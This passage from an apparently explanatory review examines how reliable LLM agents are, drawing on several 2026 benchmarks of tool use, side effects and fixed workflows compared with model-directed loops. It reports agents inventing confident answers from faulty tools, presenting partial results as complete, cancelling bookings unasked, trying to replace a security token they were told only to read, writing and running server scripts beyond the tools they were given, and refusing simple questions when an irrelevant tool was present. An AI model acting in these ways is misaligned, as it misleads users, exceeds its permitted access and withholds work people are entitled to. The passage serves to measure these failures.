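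Newer models still solve many more tasks at least once than they solve every time. *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use, requires exact changes to a product's data and gives no partial credit. Kimi-K3 solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 58.8% all three times, so it got about 29% right on some attempts and wrong on others. GPT-5.5 solved 83.0% at least once and 57.6% all three times.

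### Four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University treat repeated success as only one part of reliability. They surveyed safety practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, and found four recurring concerns. A reliable system behaves the same way each time (consistency), copes with small changes in its conditions (robustness), signals when it is likely to fail (predictability) and keeps the damage small when it does fail (safety). They turned these concerns into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

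| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits that turn one run's action sequence into another's, as a share of the longer sequence |
| | Resources | Falls from 1 towards 0 as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
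| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success has higher stated confidence than a random failure |
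| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks that have one |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check, so its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing.

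The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well. They report safety separately, as 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its expected severity.

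Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to LLM agents, because there is no agreed meaning of failure and no fixed range of requests or conditions. For example, people may disagree about whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by an unsafe route. They present their metrics as a working substitute and accept that others could reasonably choose different ones.

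### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One, GAIA, is a set of questions with short factual answers that an agent can find only by browsing the web, reading files or running code. People answer more than 90% of them correctly. The group used 165 GAIA questions at three levels of difficulty, from one or two steps at Level 1 to six or more at Level 3.

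The other benchmark was the airline part of *τ-bench*. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for the original set, these include wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Rabanser and colleagues kept the other 26 tasks, and accuracy on these was considerably higher. Predictability also improved, since an agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident when a wrong answer key marks it as failing.

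Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't offer the setting, so they ran at their defaults. Even at zero, outputs vary because of rounding in the hardware and changes in server load. Users often run models at higher temperatures, so agents may be less consistent in practice.

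GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The rewordings varied in difficulty. One published example turns a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower into a question about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. To test the effect of format changes, the researchers renamed fields and rewrote dates and times. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also judged safety violations.

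The test was set to inject tool faults, such as timeouts and server errors, on 20% of calls. Nearly every model coped well, but the test may have been mild. In the published pseudocode, the software that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. About one fault in ten would survive all three retries, so the model would receive an error on roughly 2% of calls.

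The main result is that reliability rose much less than accuracy over 24 months. Reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench* and barely on GAIA, and the three companies' models scored similarly. An earlier version of the study, described in the group's newsletter, *New Paper*, showed a similar pattern over 18 months.

The group publishes its scores on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. On the leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, accuracy ranges from 12.9% to 79.2%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.85. The most accurate agent has a reliability of 0.84, while an agent with 25.7% accuracy has a reliability of 0.82.

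The individual dimensions moved differently:

- **Consistency** improved little. Agents chose a similar mix of actions from run to run but varied the order, and on GAIA their use of tokens and computing time varied a great deal.
- **Robustness** to faults and changed formats was near its ceiling for most models. Rewording was a bigger problem. On GAIA, one agent kept only 66% of its normal accuracy when the instructions changed.
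- **Calibration** improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination on GAIA did not, and the most accurate agent there had the worst score of all 15, at 0.57.
- **Safety** improved, with fewer violations from the newest models on *τ-bench*. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The way outcome consistency is calculated may explain part of the pattern, because an agent that fails a task on every run also counts as consistent. The least accurate agent on GAIA scores 0.84 for outcome consistency, the same as the most accurate one. With 12.9% accuracy, it could not have scored below 0.55, however erratic it was. But this can't explain the whole pattern, since the metric for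 the order of actions does not depend on success. On that metric, the agent with 25.7% accuracy scored 0.76 and the one with 79.2% scored 0.61.

### Whether better models make reliability redundant

A sceptic could say that if accuracy keeps rising, reliability will rise with it, so testing reliability separately is a waste of effort. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always claims certainty.

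Rabanser and colleagues answer this objection in an appendix. They agree it holds at 100% accuracy, but say that current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below 100%, two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One, like Agent X, may fail on the same tasks every time, so developers can find and fix the failures, while the other fails on a different set each time. A model can also do well on a benchmark's exact wording but much worse on a slight variation.

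The formulas support the sceptic a little more than this reply suggests. If an agent's accuracy is *a* and its attempts are independent, pass^k must lie between *a*ᵏ (Agent Y) and *a* (Agent X). At 80% accuracy, pass^5 can be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.80, but at 99% it must be between 0.95 and 0.99. Accuracy short of 100% can therefore guarantee that an agent is fairly consistent, at least over a handful of attempts.

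The overall reliability score is also less independent of accuracy than its designers intended. An agent that always claims complete confidence gets a Brier-based score equal to its accuracy. Since agents on *τ-bench* were badly overconfident, some of their improvement in reliability may only reflect higher accuracy.

The case for measuring reliability separately from accuracy is much stronger for robustness and safety. A 99% benchmark score doesn't limit how much damage an agent can do in the other 1% of cases, or show how it will respond when a customer phrases a request unusually. For an agent that issues refunds, those are good enough reasons to test both separately.

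Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be nearly useless. They let users drop or reweight any dimension, which seems reasonable, but it means the overall score doesn't have the same meaning across applications.

### Why GAIA and τ-bench don't isolate open-endedness

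Reliability improved more on *τ-bench*, which gives the agent a fixed set of tools and a closed database, than on GAIA, which lets it use the internet. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structure may make consistent behaviour easier, but add that the benchmarks' difficulty and their own testing method could also have contributed.

The benchmarks differ in many other ways. GAIA requires an exact answer to a question, while *τ-bench* requires the right final state of a database after a conversation. On GAIA, web pages can change between runs. On *τ-bench*, a second language model plays the customer and may behave differently each time. The airline results rest on only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points.

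Rabanser and colleagues also used a different scaffold for each benchmark: a tool-calling loop for *τ-bench* and a ReAct-style loop with web browsing, code execution and file tools for GAIA. They acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different results. Both scaffolds resemble System D, and the study included no fixed workflow like System C for comparison.

The top agent on the dashboard's GAIA page is more reliable than the top agent on the page for the original 50 airline tasks, despite GAIA's slow improvement. Its overall reliability is 0.85, compared with 0.80, and its outcome consistency is 0.84, compared with 0.68. The comparison is rough because some of the airline tasks are faulty. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* page, an agent that is reliable on open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service, and vice versa.

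GAIA's three levels give a slightly better view of difficulty because the scaffold stays the same. Accuracy fell on harder questions. Outcome consistency rose for some models, perhaps because they failed the hardest questions every time, and fell for others. Resource use became less predictable for most models, and robustness showed no clear pattern. But the harder levels also need more steps, so comparing them doesn't fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of task length.

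### The same tasks in five scaffolds

The Princeton study ends with models from May 2026, so it does not include GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2. A newer test, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), includes both. It uses 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. It ran 12 models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per task at each setting. One model could not run in one scaffold without changes, which left 59 pairs of model and scaffold and 53,100 attempts.

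A typical task comes with a folder of nearly 200 files, some out of date. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at. A saved web page lists one candidate as open, but an email shows it has a private event that evening. For 90 of the tasks, another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checks the result against a list of criteria, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. Code checks the other ten tasks.

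This grading is strict. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because they did not name the files behind the decision, which the request required.

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of attempts, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 61.4%. The weakest passed 18.8%. Averaged over all pairs of model and scaffold, the success rate was 44.4% on a single attempt, 61.2% for at least one success in three attempts, and 28.2% for success in all three. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 75.1% for at least one success in three and 48.8% for all three.

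These numbers give the sceptic some support. GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than the average pair and also more consistent. It passed some of its three attempts and failed others on 26% of tasks, compared with 33% for the average pair. Even so, the most accurate model available in this test passed all three attempts on fewer than half the tasks. ShellBench did not test reworded requests, injected faults or stated confidence, so it covers much less of reliability than the Princeton metrics do.

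Agents failed at least one safety criterion in 15.7% of attempts. Among attempts that met every non-safety criterion, 9.9% failed on safety. The failures range from recommending a duplicate payment to leaving a child's school pickup out of a plan when the rubric required it. Agents failed the pickup criterion in 422 of 531 attempts. Koc and colleagues point out that several of the most-failed safety criteria they examined partly measure whether an answer is complete.

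The judge was also less dependable when it failed an agent on safety. In a sample, human reviewers agreed with 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. The 15.7% is therefore a rough measure of rubric violations, many of which may involve no harm.

The choice of scaffold made little difference to average accuracy. Across the 11 models that ran in all five scaffolds, the average ranged from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw. Differences between models accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores, and differences between scaffolds for 0.36%. The rest came mostly from how well particular models suited particular scaffolds, plus noise. The models' share was so large partly because the test included some very weak models. Among the five best models, it fell to 65.6%, and the scaffolds' share rose to 16.5%.

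A single model's pass rate could vary widely between scaffolds. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in Hermes and 53.2% in Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, where almost a fifth of its runs left no files. That looks more like an incompatibility between model and scaffold than a general weakness of either.

Scaffolds made more difference to repeated success than to success on single attempts. Averaging Koc and colleagues' results for the same 11 models gives a pass^3 of 24.5% in Claude Code and 30.7% in Pi, a gap of about six points. On single attempts, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was just over two points. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, was only 2.3 points less accurate in Claude Code than in Hermes, but its pass^3 was 8.3 points lower.

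The ranking of the scaffolds deserves little weight. Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation, and OpenClaw came first by only a hundredth of a point. When the researchers removed the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex rose from fourth to first and OpenClaw fell to fourth.

The small effect on average accuracy also doesn't mean that open-endedness is harmless, because all five scaffolds in ShellBench are versions of System D, general-purpose loops in which the model decides what to do next, and none is a System C. Agents did behave differently across the scaffolds, making 59% more tool calls in Claude Code than their own average. But the scaffolds differ in their prompts, tools and software all at once, and Koc and colleagues say that their comparison can't show which of these causes a difference.

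## Tool use and its errors

Pass rates do not show where in a run an agent went wrong. System D does most of its work through tool calls, so a single call is a good place to look for errors. When the customer asks to move from the 17 May flight to the 16 May flight, the model has to decide whether it needs a tool, choose one, fill in its inputs (arguments) and read the result.

| Stage | What System D should do | What can go wrong |
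|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to call | Look up the booking before quoting a price | Decision error: it quotes a fare from memory |
| Choosing the tool | Call the function that changes a reservation | Selection error: it cancels the reservation |
| Filling in arguments | Give the new date and her credit card | Schema error: it leaves out the card. Value error: it enters 17 May |
| Reading the result | Find the $122 economy fare | Interpretation error: it takes the fare for another cabin |

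Lists of tool errors often end at the third stage. *From Text to Voice* (2026), which tests agents on spoken requests, uses the decision, selection, schema and value errors above but has no category for misread results. ToolScan, an earlier list of seven error types that *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises, has no such category either.

### Errors at each stage

A model can make a decision error without calling a tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, first with no tool and then with a related tool that could not help. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. In one case it could name an anemometer without the tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information.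 System D might likewise refuse to tell a customer the time difference between Philadelphia and London because none of its tools covers time zones. Two of the six models were barely affected, and a one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope recovered most of the lost answers.

The opposite mistake is to call a tool for something the model already knows, which wastes money and time. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that telling the model to make fewer calls suppressed necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones.

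Selection errors can come from misunderstanding the customer. *FAMA* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents' failures, gives the example of an agent that processes a return when the customer wanted an exchange.

Software can prevent many schema errors by restricting the model's output to requests that match the tool's definition. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes a strict mode for Claude that does this. Strict mode cannot catch a wrong date, such as 17 May instead of 16 May, because both dates match the definition.

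Errors in reading the result are harder to catch, particularly when the tool is at fault. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 simulated tasks and put one fault into most runs. Some faults produced an explicit error message, such as a timeout. Others changed the returned value but kept its format, such as by changing a number 20% to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message but only 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so they may not have actually detected the fault in some of the 58.8%.

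If System D's flight search returned $82 instead of $122, the agent could offer the customer a $107 refund instead of $67, and the search result would look normal. Kraishan added an instruction to check every result, but it made no measurable difference for the two Claude models that received it. A check in the scaffold, such as comparing the fare with a second source, may be a better safeguard.

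A result can also be accurate but incomplete. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes a tool that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent then presents them as the full set. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident, invented answer. The agents typically accepted the bad data when they first received it.

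### Stable tool choice and correct results

If errors at the second stage matter most, an agent that picks the same tools every time should do better than one that varies. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested this with six models from 2024 and 2025 on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and emailing her about a moved meeting. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 1,140 runs. The ten simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any differences between runs came from the models.

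The agents were more consistent in which tools they called than in the arguments they passed. On a scale from 0 to 1, tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.87, and arguments had an average overlap of 0.69. Combinations of model and task with a sequence similarity of at least 0.90 were correct in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Argument consistency was not significantly correlated with correctness (*r* = 0.12). Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless, and that a stable tool sequence can indicate reliability when the correct answers are not available.

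The link between stability and correctness is a correlation, because Yagubyan measured stability but did not change it. Part of the correlation comes from the scoring. A run counts as correct only if it uses every required tool, so an agent that skips a required tool in three of ten runs lowers its similarity and automatically fails those three runs. The task can also affect both stability and correctness. Vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" produced less stable sequences than clear ones, and a request that is hard to interpret may also be hard to get right. Differences between models could also contribute. Llama 3.3 70B had a similarity of 0.71, well below the others, and a weaker model may both vary more and make more mistakes.

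The correlation between similarity and correctness across all combinations was also fairly weak, at 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. A better test would take one model and one task, fix the order of tools in some runs, and see whether those runs succeeded more often than the rest.

The finding about arguments probably does not apply far beyond this test. Much of the variation was in wording, such as "Alice" versus "alice" in a search that ignores capitals, and the scoring checked only key arguments. But many of System D's arguments have only one right value, including the reservation number, the date and the card for the refund. *From Text to Voice* reports that wrong values were the largest category of failure for the speech model Qwen3-Omni, at 39.5%.

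Yagubyan also suggests monitoring only an agent's first two tool calls, since 60% of divergences between runs began there. But even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, so runs had few later chances to diverge. Monitoring only the first two calls in longer tasks would require separate evidence.

### A wider set of possible actions

A terminal lets an agent do far more than a list of specific functions does. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) found that agents with a terminal failed less often than agents with such a list, so greater freedom does not always reduce reliability. They tested 729 tasks on three business platforms, including ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests and which employs the researchers.

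One study ran the same four models with different interfaces. Some agents had curated tools, a ready-made set of functions such as "create incident". Others had a terminal and could write their own requests to the platform's programming interface (API). On ServiceNow, the agents with curated tools completed 11.5% to 18.5% of tasks, depending on the model, while the terminal agents completed 73.6% to 79.1%.

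The main reason was missing functions. The 83 curated tools covered only some of the requests that ServiceNow's API accepts, and 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks had no suitable tool. When asked to order an iPad, an agent with curated tools found it in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket and failed. The terminal agent made several malformed requests, corrected them and placed the order.

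The agents with curated tools did better on the other 120 tasks, completing 24.2% to 39.2% of them, but the terminal agents still completed 75.8% to 86.7%. Many curated tools let the agent set only a few of the fields the API accepts, so an agent could have a suitable tool and still be unable to complete the task.

Bechard and colleagues then replaced the curated tools with a single general tool that could send any request to the API, but gave the agent no terminal or files. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate on ServiceNow rose from 11.5% to 72.6%, almost matching the terminal agent's 73.6%. Most of the terminal agent's advantage therefore came from access to the whole API, not from the terminal.

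This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more freedom makes agents less reliable, because an agent cannot reliably do a task its tools do not allow. The gap was much smaller on ERPNext, a business-management platform, because its curated tools, though only seven, could create, read and update any type of record. On that platform, agents with curated tools completed 55.6% to 68.9% of tasks, and agents with a terminal completed 67.6% to 76.8%.

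According to Anthropic, Claude gets significantly worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 available, so the company recommends loading tool descriptions only when the model searches for them. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites two studies in which accuracy fell as the list of tools grew or as developers added similar ones. But a short list can still allow a very wide range of actions if it includes a general request tool.

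Comparisons across tasks can also exaggerate the effect of a long tool list. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a test of agents that operate a computer, accuracy dropped sharply on tasks with many available tools. But agents that used only the screen, without the tools, also did worse on those tasks, which suggests the tasks themselves were harder.

Bechard and colleagues also tested whether agents could handle every version of a recurring job. Each type of ServiceNow task came in ten versions with different records and values. Unlike pass^k, which repeats the same request, this test measures success across different requests. Wider access helped here too. The terminal agents completed all ten versions for between 9.1% and 45.5% of task types, depending on the model, while the curated agents did not do so for any type.

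The comparison used unmodified public tool sets, and a more complete set would probably do better. The model chose the next step in every agent, so the experiment varied only one part of open-endedness, the permitted actions. It provides no evidence about whether code or a model should control the order of steps.

### Write access and side effects

If System B misreads the airline's rules, the customer gets a wrong answer that she can check before acting on it. System D may cancel her ticket because of the same mistake. The cancellation is a side effect, a change to the outside world that the task did not call for, and apologizing afterward does not restore her seat.

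Agents therefore need to recognise when they should not act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version of the task. The other version changes one detail, for example by removing necessary information, so that the agent should refuse or ask a question. Across 17 models, agents were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted, but 59.1% when they should not have. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

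In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. They could have checked the new booking before cancelling the old one. Write access did not make the models more cautious. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that would change something and 61.8% of tasks that asked only for information. Some of the problems appeared only during the run. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the warning sign in a tool result, so the error was again at the reading stage, but this time it led to an action.

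A terminal gives an agent more ways to cause side effects, although Bechard and colleagues found few. On tasks that asked only for information, terminal agents tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs, compared with 2 of 466 for agents with curated tools. In the clearest case, three of the four models tried to replace a security token they had been asked only to read. The researchers checked the requests that agents sent, not everything that changed on the platform, so they may have missed some effects.

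Giving agents only curated tools also did not fully restrict what they could do. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, agents that lacked the right tool used a permitted one to create a script and run it on the server. Bechard and colleagues recommend limiting the account the agent uses, for instance to read-only access, because the limits apply however the agent reaches the data. For the airline, an account that cannot issue refunds above a set amount would be safer than prompting the agent not to issue them.

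### WorkBench in 2024 and 2026

Agents cause harmful side effects on short office tasks much less often than they did in 2024. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) reran their 2024 benchmark, WorkBench, on 24 models. The agent gets 26 tools and up to 20 steps for each of 690 tasks, such as booking a meeting or updating a customer record. Code checks whether the calendar, inbox and other databases end up in the correct state. The best agent in 2024, which used GPT-4, completed 43% of tasks and caused harmful side effects in 26%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% and caused them in 1.9%.

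The table shows some of the results. The last column divides the tasks with side effects by all failed tasks.

| Model | Completed | Side effects | Failures with a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024 test) | 43% | 26% | 46% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.0% | 18.1% | 45% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 61.4% | 30.4% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 15.1% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 16.8% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% | 77% |
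| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 2.5% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | 81% |

Styles and Miller conclude that capability and safety improve together, which is broadly true of the best models. Less capable models with similar completion rates can differ a lot in safety. GPT-5.1 and Mistral Medium 3.5 both completed about 60% of tasks, but Mistral's model caused side effects far more often.

The paper's own figures contradict its claim that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. Claude Fable 5 failed about 16 tasks, and about 13 of those failures had a side effect. Side effects became rarer because agents failed less often, not because the remaining failures were milder.

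The jump from 43% to 97.7% somewhat overstates the models' progress. Styles and Miller corrected errors in the benchmark, and when they ran GPT-4 on both versions, its score rose from 49% to 57%. They also replaced the old scaffold, which extracted tool calls from ordinary text, with one that uses structured requests. The tasks have been public since 2024, so they may be in newer models' training data.

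The kinds of error have changed as well. In 2024, agents often wrote tool calls in the wrong format or copied a sample email address from a tool's description. The best models now almost never do either, and they reliably find free calendar slots, but they still misread results. Some search tools return at most five items, and a model may assume the five calendar events it receives are the full list. In another task, the agent was told to book a meeting with a colleague only if the colleague had overdue work. The colleague had tasks due that day but none overdue, and the model booked the meeting anyway.

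For short tasks with clear instructions and working tools, the best agents now nearly always choose the right tool and give it the right arguments. Claude Fable 5's accuracy of 97.7% would imply a pass^5 of at least 89%, even if its errors were independent from one attempt to the next. The much lower pass rates on ShellBench suggest that agents are less reliable on messier work. Even with simple requests, an airline handling 1,000 a day would still have to find and undo about 19 wrong changes daily at Claude Fable 5's rate of side effects.

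## Fixed workflows, model-directed loops and teams of agents compared

The WorkBench and ServiceNow experiments varied the model or the tools, but the model always chose the next step. To find out how much that freedom reduces reliability, researchers have to keep the task and the model the same and vary whether the model sets the order of the steps. For the airline, this would mean sending the same customers to System C, the workflow, and System D, the loop.

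### The engineering argument

In its 2024 post separating workflows from agents, Anthropic recommends starting with a single model call and adding complexity only when this demonstrably improves the results. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictable handling, and agents for problems where developers can't predict the number of steps or write down a fixed path. Agents cost more and their errors can compound, so Anthropic advises testing them extensively in a closed environment.

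A workflow can also make each step easier, because each model call handles one small job. Code can check the result before the next call begins. System C, for example, can confirm that the model has extracted a valid date before searching for flights.

The post draws on work with dozens of teams, but it gives no measurements comparing the two designs. It also lists customer support, the airline's problem, as a natural fit for more open-ended agents, because support combines conversation with actions and has a clear measure of success.

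*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024), an early test of fixed workflows against agents in software repair, followed a set sequence: find the faulty code, write candidate repairs, then test them. It outscored the open-source coding agents of its day on a set of real GitHub issues, but the lead did not last. Developers trained later models to work in loops, and in products such as Claude Code and Codex the model decides which files to open and which tests to run. The result is therefore better evidence about the agents of 2024 than about workflows in general.

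### Nineteen tasks with one model

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison, covering 19 tasks from date puzzles to questions about tax rules. For each task, it compared a workflow built for that task, a ReAct loop with the same tools, and a single model call with the loop's prompt and no tools. Some of the tools were "pseudo-tools", which look like ordinary functions but pass part of the problem to another model call that sees only that part. All three versions used DeepSeek-V3.1.

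| Task | Workflow | Loop | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (financial reports) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| RuleArena (tax rules) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| *τ-bench* (retail customers) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Date puzzles | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Looking up penguins in a table | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| **Average accuracy, all 19 tasks** | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
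| **Average cost per 100 examples** | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.44 |

The workflow was more accurate than the loop on 12 tasks and less accurate on 7. The loop cost more on all 19. FinQA and the tax questions account for about half of the gap in average accuracy. Without them, the averages would be 0.64 for the workflow and 0.60 for the loop. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Several tasks had 100 test questions, which gives a score of 0.6 a standard error of about 0.05, and the loop's largest lead on any task was 0.09.

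More complex setups sometimes made the same model perform worse. The single call beat both other versions on three tasks, including the penguin questions, and on FinQA it answered almost twice as many questions correctly as the loop. Kumar and colleagues report that the loop's tool calls often failed because of syntax or content errors. The best models of 2026 rarely make formatting errors on WorkBench's office tasks, so a newer model might lose less accuracy in a loop.

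The workflows also had a large advantage in preparation. Over about six weeks, each researcher tuned one to three of them on practice data, while the loop ran with a default prompt generated from the task description. The loop therefore lacked both the fixed sequence and the researchers' knowledge of how to solve each task. That knowledge helped even without a workflow, since tuning the prompts for single calls raised average accuracy from 0.47 to 0.56, the same as the loop's. Without instructions that suggested a procedure, the tuned prompts reached only 0.50. The comparison doesn't include a loop with the same procedure in its prompt, so it doesn't show how much of the workflows' lead comes from having code in control.

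The design of the tools also mattered a lot. The researchers had a model study records of earlier runs and propose its own pseudo-tools. On eight of the tasks, a loop with these tools averaged 0.54, a loop with the human-designed tools averaged 0.44, and the human-designed workflow averaged 0.55. But the loop with the model-designed tools cost $11.17 per 100 examples, while the workflow cost $0.49.

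The best results came from workflows that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in advance as code and revised after seeing their failures. With model-designed tools, these workflows averaged 0.76 on the eight tasks. Some of that gain came from shortcuts on three tasks, where the generated code found answers by pattern matching and search without calling a language model. On three sets of reasoning puzzles where the researchers saw no shortcuts, the model-written workflows still generally beat the human ones. A model can therefore choose the steps of a workflow, as long as it does so before the run and can test its choice.

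*τ-bench*'s retail task is the closest to the airline's problem. The workflow used a model call to sort customers into several fixed procedures and succeeded with 52% of customers, while the loop succeeded with 56%. The loop's small lead fits Anthropic's advice on customer support, but the loop cost $7.03 per 100 customers, compared with $4.75 for the workflow.

### Consistency and cost

*FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency from run to run, which Kumar and colleagues did not. The paper's program finds the most common sequence of tool calls in records of solved tasks, turns it into a workflow, and improves the workflow by running it on past requests. The finished workflow fixes the order of the steps, but a model still picks the particular tool and its arguments at each step.

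They compared these workflows with a ReAct loop on requests about finance, sports, travel and weather. Both used GPT-4o-mini, and a language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The workflows averaged 0.74 and the loop 0.63. The researchers then repeated 50 requests from each area ten times and calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean), which was 62% lower for the workflows. The workflows' higher mean would by itself lower this figure by only about 15%.

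Results for AFlow, an older workflow generator, support the same conclusion. Its workflows contained only model calls and no real tools, and they averaged 0.62, almost the same as the loop. But the published percentages imply that their coefficient of variation was only about half the loop's. Fixing the steps may therefore make a system more consistent even without making it more accurate. Part of the difference could instead come from tool failures, which can't affect a workflow without tools. Hao and colleagues also used a small, old model, and their workflows took at least 24% longer to run than the loop.

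Some jobs don't need a language model to run them. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of automating the retrieval of breast-scan reports from a laboratory's web portal. One was a conventional script that clicked through the portal in a set order, and the other was a browser agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

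| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions about which reports to download | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Reports missed, first round | 0 | 5 |
| Reports missed, second round | 0 | 0 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

Schulz and colleagues call the script and the agent equally reliable because both completed every stage of the process for every registered patient. That seems inconsistent with the five reports that the agent missed. The script was at least as reliable and cost about a sixth as much. But the study didn't test the situation in which an agent would be most useful, because the portal's layout stayed the same throughout, and scripts tend to break when a layout changes.

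Loops can also waste effort on easy tasks. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe an agent that spent several minutes rereading a website's files before it swapped one icon for another. They measure this waste as

```
redundancy = (actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost
```

where the minimum is the cheapest run that reliably succeeds. A redundancy of 4 means that the agent spent five times as much as it needed to.

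Yin and Feng's remedy is to have the agent estimate which files and steps a task needs, try the smallest plan, and look further only if a check fails. In a simulation of 121 code edits, this cut costs by 85% compared with reading as much as possible first, and both approaches always succeeded. Yin and Feng designed the wasteful strategy themselves, so the 85% doesn't measure how much any real agent wastes. The saving was 16% against a stronger strategy that adjusted how much it read. A live GPT-4o agent tested on a real software library also read more than it needed to, but by less than in the simulation. A loop's extra cost therefore depends partly on how the developer tells the model to explore.

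### Where loops do better

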